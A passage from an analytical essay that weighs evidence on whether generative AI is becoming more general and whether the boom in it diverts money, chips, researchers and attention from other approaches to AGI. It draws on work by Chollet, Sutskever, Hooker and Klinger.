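Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, agreed on ten tasks for AI to attempt by the end of 2027 and proposed that success in at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. The tasks include learning the basics of a new video game within hours, translating proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check, and writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. Most people could manage some of the tasks, such as the video game, but hardly anyone could do eight. The tasks are also varied, and several need human judges instead of a checking program.

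A more modest result would also count against the critics' view. Suppose one system, without special preparation, took on several jobs its developers had not foreseen, in fields where experts have to judge the work, and the experts did so without knowing who had done it. If the system learned the jobs about as quickly as new employees do, the replies about checkable answers and narrow practice would both fail.

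### What experts expected

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics, in which 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. Critics often cite this figure, but the question did not specify what counts as scaling. Somebody who expected AGI to come from language models plus a new training method could have answered "unlikely". The survey also came out before GPT-5, Astra and the mathematical results of 2026.

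The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel a different question in April and May 2026. Its definition of AGI required a system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median forecast for the date was 2050. The question was about timing, so the answers don't show whether the experts expect generative models to reach AGI.

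Experts have also underestimated recent progress. The mathematician Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050, according to Understanding AI. Forecasters with strong records had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. Events with a 10% chance do sometimes happen, so this is only mild evidence that the forecasters were wrong, and it concerns mathematics, where progress has been fastest.

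Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite Shane Legg's definition of intelligence against the claim that AGI has arrived. Legg is now Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, and VentureBeat reports that on 25 November he moved his forecast for AGI earlier, after keeping it unchanged for nearly two decades.

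## Whether spending on generative AI takes resources from generalisation research

Even if generative models are becoming more general, spending the same money and effort on other research might have achieved more. François Chollet made this argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2024, when he said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by "probably like 5-10 years". He said it had prompted the other leading companies to stop publishing their most advanced research, and had created excitement that drew nearly everyone into work on language models, which he called an "off-ramp" on the path to AGI. In 2015 and 2016, he said, a thousand times fewer people worked on AI, yet progress was faster because they explored more directions.

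Chollet did not explain how he arrived at five to ten years. ChatGPT was about a year and a half old at the time, and GPT-3 was four. Even if all progress had stopped when GPT-3 came out, the field would have lost four years, so at least part of the delay was still to come. His figure is therefore largely a forecast that the field would stay on the wrong path for years.

Ilya Sutskever made a similar complaint in November 2025, when he told Patel that scaling had "sucked out all the air in the room" and left AI with more companies than ideas. He said companies like scaling because they know roughly what they will get from buying more data and computing power, whereas paying researchers to look for a new idea may produce nothing. But he blamed scaling, not language models as such, and he thought the "age of scaling", which he dated to roughly 2020 to 2025, was ending. He expected a return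 to research, this time with much bigger computers.

Both men stood to benefit from the argument. Chollet was launching the ARC Prize that day to attract people to new ideas, and Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, presents itself as a research company. Their claims may still be right, but they need evidence. Generative AI could take resources from other research by absorbing money, computing hardware or researchers, by making companies secretive, or by changing what reviewers and funders reward.

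### Data centres and research budgets

Private investment in AI is large. Quartz, reporting on Stanford's AI Index for 2026, put it at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, though the Chinese figure leaves out a great deal of government money. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the world's computing capacity for AI has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. AI data centres can now draw 29.6 gigawatts, about as much as New York state uses at peak demand.

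These totals are a poor measure of what other research has lost. Much of the money pays for chips, buildings and electricity, and investors expect a return on it. A company that decided against a new data centre would probably build something else it could sell, or keep the money, rather than give it to a university group working on program synthesis.

Research budgets are better evidence on this question. Patel cited public estimates that OpenAI spends $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments, excluding the cost of running models for users. Sutskever replied that large companies divide their research computing among many products and kinds of data, so much less is available for any one new idea.

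Public budgets are smaller still. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* reports that US federal agencies spent $1.5 billion on AI in 2021, about as much as Google spent on its DeepMind laboratory in 2019. A proposed public computing service for American researchers would cost $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year, which is less than a tenth of the estimate for OpenAI's experiments.

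Alternatives can receive a much smaller share of the money without receiving less money. The figures in this example are invented:

| | Before the boom | After the boom |
|---|---|---|
| Total research budget | $100 million | $2 billion |
| Share for alternatives to generative models | 50% | 5% |
| Money for alternatives | $50 million | $100 million |
| Cost of one researcher, including computing | $500,000 | $1.5 million |
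| Researchers working on alternatives | 100 | 67 |

The share for alternatives falls to a tenth of what it was, but the total grows twentyfold, so their funding doubles. Whether this looks like a collapse or a success depends on whether one looks only at shares or only at dollars.

The last two rows show how research on alternatives could shrink even when its budget grows. In the example, the boom triples the cost of a researcher because companies bid up salaries and chip prices, so the larger budget pays for a third fewer people. If the cost had only doubled, the number of researchers would have stayed at 100. We therefore need to know what the money buys, as well as how much there is, to tell whether the boom has displaced other research.

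Chollet's comparison with 2015 has the same problem. If the field really has a thousand times as many people now, and only one in a thousand worked on other approaches, that group would still be as large as the entire field was then. He may still be right that a small, varied field produces better ideas than a large, uniform one, but in that case the field would have lost variety rather than resources.

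### Chips that suit one kind of model

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that an idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Its main example is neural networks. By 1989, researchers had most of the necessary parts, including backpropagation, which calculates how each weight should change. But most of the field did not accept deep networks as promising until about three decades later.

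Hooker attributes much of the delay to the processors of the time, which were good at following complicated instructions one after another. Neural networks need huge numbers of simple multiplications at once, and graphics chips, developed for video games, turned out to be good at this. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

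She fears that today's chips could hold back other ideas, as the old processors held back neural networks. Capsule networks, for example, are a design for recognising images that was meant to keep track of how the parts of an object fit together. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips that manufacturers have optimised for the usual kind of network. Designing a new chip takes two or three years and typically costs $30 million to $80 million, so manufacturers prefer to build for methods that already have paying customers.

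*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the argument to generative AI. It warns that developers may concentrate on transformers because they suit the hardware, and neglect text diffusion, which typically produces a passage by refining all of it in several rounds. Text diffusion is also generative, so the hardware lottery can hold back a better generative model as easily as an alternative to generative models.

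How much this matters depends on the alternative. LeCun's JEPA systems are neural networks and can use the same chips as language models. Chollet's proposed program search would use a neural network to guide the search, though the search itself might run better on ordinary processors. Approaches that need entirely new hardware, such as chips modelled on the brain, could lose the most.

Hooker's history also gives some reason for optimism. People who bought video games unintentionally paid for the chips that made neural networks practical. The data centres of the 2020s could similarly help an approach that is now too slow to test. Sutskever similarly said that researchers in the 1990s had good ideas, but their computers were too small to demonstrate them convincingly.

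He also thinks that testing a new idea rarely needs the largest computers. AlexNet, the image classifier that helped start the deep learning boom in 2012, used two graphics chips. No experiment in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer used more than 64 chips, which he estimated were equivalent to about two of today's. Patel objected that the transformer became standard only after people had tested it with more and more computing power, and Sutskever agreed. So a small laboratory can probably still discover an important idea, but it may need a rich company to show that the idea works at scale.

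Researchers also have some influence over hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) advises them to write algorithms for new kinds of chip before the chips are widely available, which would give manufacturers a reason to produce them. This is sensible advice, but manufacturers will still want a large market first.

### Where researchers go

The best-known evidence about where AI researchers work comes from a 2023 paper in *Science* by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, which Brookings summarises. In 2020, companies hired nearly 70% of new AI PhDs in North America, up from 21% in 2004. In the life sciences, the figure was between 30% and 40% over the same period. The number of AI faculty leaving universities for companies had risen eightfold since 2006.

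Companies also had far more computing power. In 2021, their image-recognition models were on average 29 times larger than those from universities. Academic demand for graphics chips on Canada's national research platform had grown 25-fold since 2013, and the platform could meet only 20% of it. Thompson told MIT Sloan that the data confirmed the worry that academics would be priced out.

These figures show a shift towards industry, but not necessarily away from generalisation research. Many researchers work on generalisation at companies, and a university researcher can spend a career making small improvements to language models. The figures are also shares rather than totals. The share of new PhDs who did not go to companies fell from 79% in 2004 to about 30% in 2020, but the number who stayed outside industry still rose if there were more than about 2.6 times as many graduates in 2020 as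 in 2004.

Slashdot's *Risk of 'Industrial Capture' Looms Over AI Revolution*, quoting a Financial Times article, includes more direct testimony from Ahmed, who said that many researchers he and his colleagues spoke to had abandoned lines of research because they couldn't compete with industry. His example, that academics could not build large language models like GPT-4, doesn't clearly support Chollet. Researchers who give up on building these models may well turn to cheaper problems, including the ones Chollet wants them to work on. Industry's dominance could therefore lead some academics to work on alternatives, even as high salaries draw others away.

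More recent hiring data don't settle this. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, but this figure doesn't show what they study.

### Secrecy

Chollet's claim that companies have stopped sharing their research has good support. According to Stanford HAI's index, developers released 80 of 95 notable models in 2025 without the code used to train them, and made that code open source for only four. In 2020, the two groups were about the same size. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, amount of training data or training time of several of their largest models. According to a Fudan University commentary on the index, the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades companies on what they disclose, fell from 58 to 40.

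The harm to generalisation research is harder to judge, and Chollet's two reasons are in some tension. If language models are a diversion from AGI, as he argues, it shouldn't matter very much to AGI that companies keep their recipes for building them secret.

He could reply that companies also hide results that would help everyone. He said in the same interview that the big laboratories had tried his ARC puzzles, done badly and published nothing. Other researchers would have benefited from knowing which methods had failed. Mike Knoop, who co-founded the ARC Prize with him, added that open publication had produced the transformer. Keeping it secret in 2017 might have slowed the whole field, including work on language models.

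Secrecy has also spread to people working on generalisation. When Patel asked how people learn so well from so little, Sutskever said that he had many opinions about it but that circumstances made it hard to discuss them. Sutskever, himself a critic of the age of scaling, is withholding ideas about the problem that critics say the field neglects. He presumably has commercial reasons, and the boom has strengthened them by making such ideas more valuable.

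Some AI work remains open, however. Stanford HAI found that the number of AI publications was still growing in 2025, and that models anyone may download, modify and share were the second most common kind of release. OLMo 3.1 Think, an open model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, matched xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer weights, largely because its developers chose their training data carefully. Researchers can inspect an open model's data, which helps them study how training affects generalisation.

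### What the field rewards

People can lose interest in an approach even when it has money and computers. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos looked for signs of this in a large online archive of research papers in *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020). They used software to identify the AI papers posted up to August 2020 and sort their contents into more than 500 topics, and measured how varied the topics were each year.

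One of their three measures adds up, over all pairs of different topics i and j,

pᵢ · pⱼ · dᵢⱼ,

where pᵢ and pⱼ are the topics' shares of the research and dᵢⱼ is the distance between them, which is large if few papers combine the two. Suppose a field has only two topics, neural networks and symbolic logic, with a distance of 0.8. If each has half the papers, the diversity is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. (The 2 is there because the sum counts each pair in both orders.) If logic shrinks to 10% of the papers, the diversity falls to 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.144.

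By this measure and a simpler one, diversity rose strongly after 2012 as deep learning spread to new uses, then stopped rising in 2017. A third measure, which ignores how many papers each topic has, levelled off at a different time. Topics linked to symbolic methods declined, while computer vision and language grew.

Klinger and colleagues also found that papers with company authors covered a narrower range of topics than other papers. Companies specialised in deep learning, advertising, recommendation systems and hardware, and did less research on health and ethics. When the researchers compared individual organisations and adjusted for size, companies were narrower in 15 of 18 versions of the analysis, but the difference was statistically clear in only five. Some of the narrowest organisations were universities, including MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon, which often work with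 companies.

Company papers were also cited more often, about 26 times on average compared with about 14 for other papers. The gap remained roughly twofold after the researchers allowed for topic and year. If other scientists follow the work they cite, company papers could influence the direction of the whole field even though they are a minority.

The study is the best evidence that AI research stopped becoming more varied, but it supports Chollet's claim only indirectly. Its data end more than two years before ChatGPT, so it can't show how the boom in generative AI affected research. It also measures the variety of topics rather than the amount of work on generalisation. A paper on how to make neural networks generalise would count as more deep learning, while a paper on symbolic scheduling would count as variety. Klinger and colleagues acknowledge that relative measures may underestimate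 the range of ideas in a growing field. About 60% of the AI papers they found dated from after 2018, so a topic's share of papers could fall even as the number of papers on it grew.

They also review economic models that explain why a field might narrow too much. In one, by Daron Acemoglu, researchers choose between improving the dominant technology and working on an alternative. The alternative may be very valuable if the dominant technology later disappoints, but much of that value will go to other people, so too few researchers choose it, even if everyone is well informed and sensible. Such a model shows how displacement could happen, but it isn't evidence that it has happened in AI.

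Benchmarks can have a similar effect. Chollet said that a benchmark becomes popular once somebody makes a first breakthrough on it, because other groups then try to beat the result. His ARC puzzles were too hard for existing methods, so for years few people worked on them. Knoop was surprised that hardly anyone he knew in the field had heard of them. Public funders may not correct this. Klinger and colleagues point out that governments also want quick economic results and find it hard to judge unconventional proposals.

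### Money for other approaches

The boom has also paid for work outside the mainstream. Safe Superintelligence had raised $3 billion by November 2025, and LeCun's AMI Labs raised roughly $1 billion in March 2026. Chollet and Knoop founded Ndea to work on program synthesis. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, founded Ineffable Intelligence to pursue reinforcement learning.

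The $4 billion that Safe Superintelligence and AMI Labs raised is about 1.4% of the US private investment that Quartz reports, but more than twice what US federal agencies spent on all AI research in 2021. Investors probably would not have given such sums to companies with no products if ChatGPT had not led them to believe that AI could be enormously profitable.

The ARC Prize is a smaller but clearer case. The first competition, in 2020, offered about $20,000. The 2024 competition offered over $1 million, including $500,000 for the first team to reach 85%, and the 2026 competition offered $2 million. Entrants have to publish their solutions to win, which counters the secrecy Chollet complained about.

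Progress in language models also drew Knoop to the problem, which brought money and attention to an alternative. He was helping to run Zapier, a software company, when he read a paper in January 2022 about getting language models to reason step by step. It surprised him so much that he gave up his executive role to do AI research, which eventually led him back to Chollet's puzzles.

These companies may not all be alternatives, though. Sutskever has not said publicly what his company is building, so outsiders can't tell how far its methods differ from those of OpenAI or Google. Some of the $3 billion may pay for a new way of training generative models.

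### Research inside the AI companies

How much generative AI spending takes from generalisation research depends heavily on whether the large companies' own work on reasoning and memory counts as such research. If it does, OpenAI and its competitors may be spending more on generalisation than the whole field did before the boom. If only 2% of the estimated $5 billion to $6 billion for OpenAI's experiments went to this work, that would be $100 million to $120 million a year, at least 50 times the ARC Prize's money for 2026.

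Chollet's own predictions offer a test. In the June 2024 interview, Patel said that friends of his who expected AGI soon thought developers could fairly easily add deliberate reasoning to language models within a couple of years, by rewarding chains of thought that led to correct answers. Chollet's intuition was that this was "the very hard and unobvious part", but he said the question was empirical.

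Six months later, Chollet credited OpenAI's o3 with "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models", as Willison (2024) reported. The company he said had delayed AGI by years had improved the ability he thought the field was neglecting. This is strong evidence that work on language models is not simply a diversion. Chollet could still be right about the delay, because the same advance might have come sooner in a more open and varied field.

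A reasonable rule would be to count research if it makes a system better at tasks nobody prepared it for. By this rule, o3's reasoning counts at least in part. So does test-time training, which Chollet described in the interview as effectively program synthesis, with the language model supplying the building blocks. Methods that let an agent carry lessons from one task to the next count too, even if its weights stay fixed. A new set of accounting tasks for training a model wouldn't count unless it also made the model better at something other than accounting.

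The rule would still be difficult to apply. The same experiment can both improve reasoning in general and raise a score on one benchmark. Several studies have also found that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. Companies don't publish how they divide their research budgets, so outsiders can't say whether the figure is 2% or 40%.

### What would have happened otherwise

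To measure displacement, one would need to compare two amounts:

displacement = generalisation research without the boom − generalisation research with it.

Only the second amount exists, and even that is hard to measure. Hooker similarly argues that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

Extending the trend from before the boom doesn't solve the problem, because deep learning had been drawing people away from other methods since about 2012. Researchers may also have left those methods for good reasons, such as finding that a neural network did the job better than hand-written rules. Klinger and colleagues concede that some of the variety they measured may have reflected inertia or a lack of skills, which wouldn't be worth preserving. They also say that their evidence is descriptive and can't establish what companies' involvement caused.

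It would help if companies reported how much computing power they use for exploratory research, for training products and for serving customers. Klinger and colleagues suggest following researchers who move from universities to companies to see whether their research topics change. Comparing them with similar researchers who stayed at universities would show how much of any change came from the move.

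Shortages of computing power could provide something closer to an experiment. A public platform that can't meet demand has to refuse some requests, and those it narrowly refuses are probably much like those it narrowly accepts. Suppose that three years later 60% of the accepted group still worked on an alternative to language models, compared with 45% of the refused group. Lack of computing power would then be the likely reason for the 15-point difference. (These figures are invented too.)

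Such studies could measure the effects of hardware or hiring. They would be much less useful for testing Chollet's main complaint, that excitement about language models drew attention away from everything else. The excitement reached the whole field at once, so there is no unaffected group of AI researchers to compare with the rest.

### If the money ran out

If generative AI is taking resources from other research, a collapse in its funding might release them. Some resources would become cheaper. Companies with spare chips would rent them out for less, and universities could hire people who now cost too much. In the invented example above, a lower cost per researcher would help alternatives even if their budget didn't grow.

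But alternatives depend on many of the same investors. Safe Superintelligence had no product in November 2025, and when Patel asked how it would make money, Sutskever said that the answer would reveal itself. If investors lose interest, a company like that can continue only until its cash runs out, because it has no customers. OpenAI and its competitors could keep selling what they have already built, though some have enormous bills for data centres.

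Hooker gives an example of what can happen when an unusual approach loses its funding. In the 1980s, Thinking Machines built the Connection Machine, a computer with an unconventional parallel design. The company went bankrupt after its initial funding from the US defence research agency DARPA ran out.

The effect on research would also depend on why investment collapsed. If investors lost faith because language models kept failing at unfamiliar tasks, some might fund people who had predicted those failures. If they withdrew because of a financial crisis or a general belief that AI had been oversold, they would probably cut everything labelled AI. Public money could protect research in either case, but US federal spending on AI in 2021 was only a fraction of what companies now spend on research.
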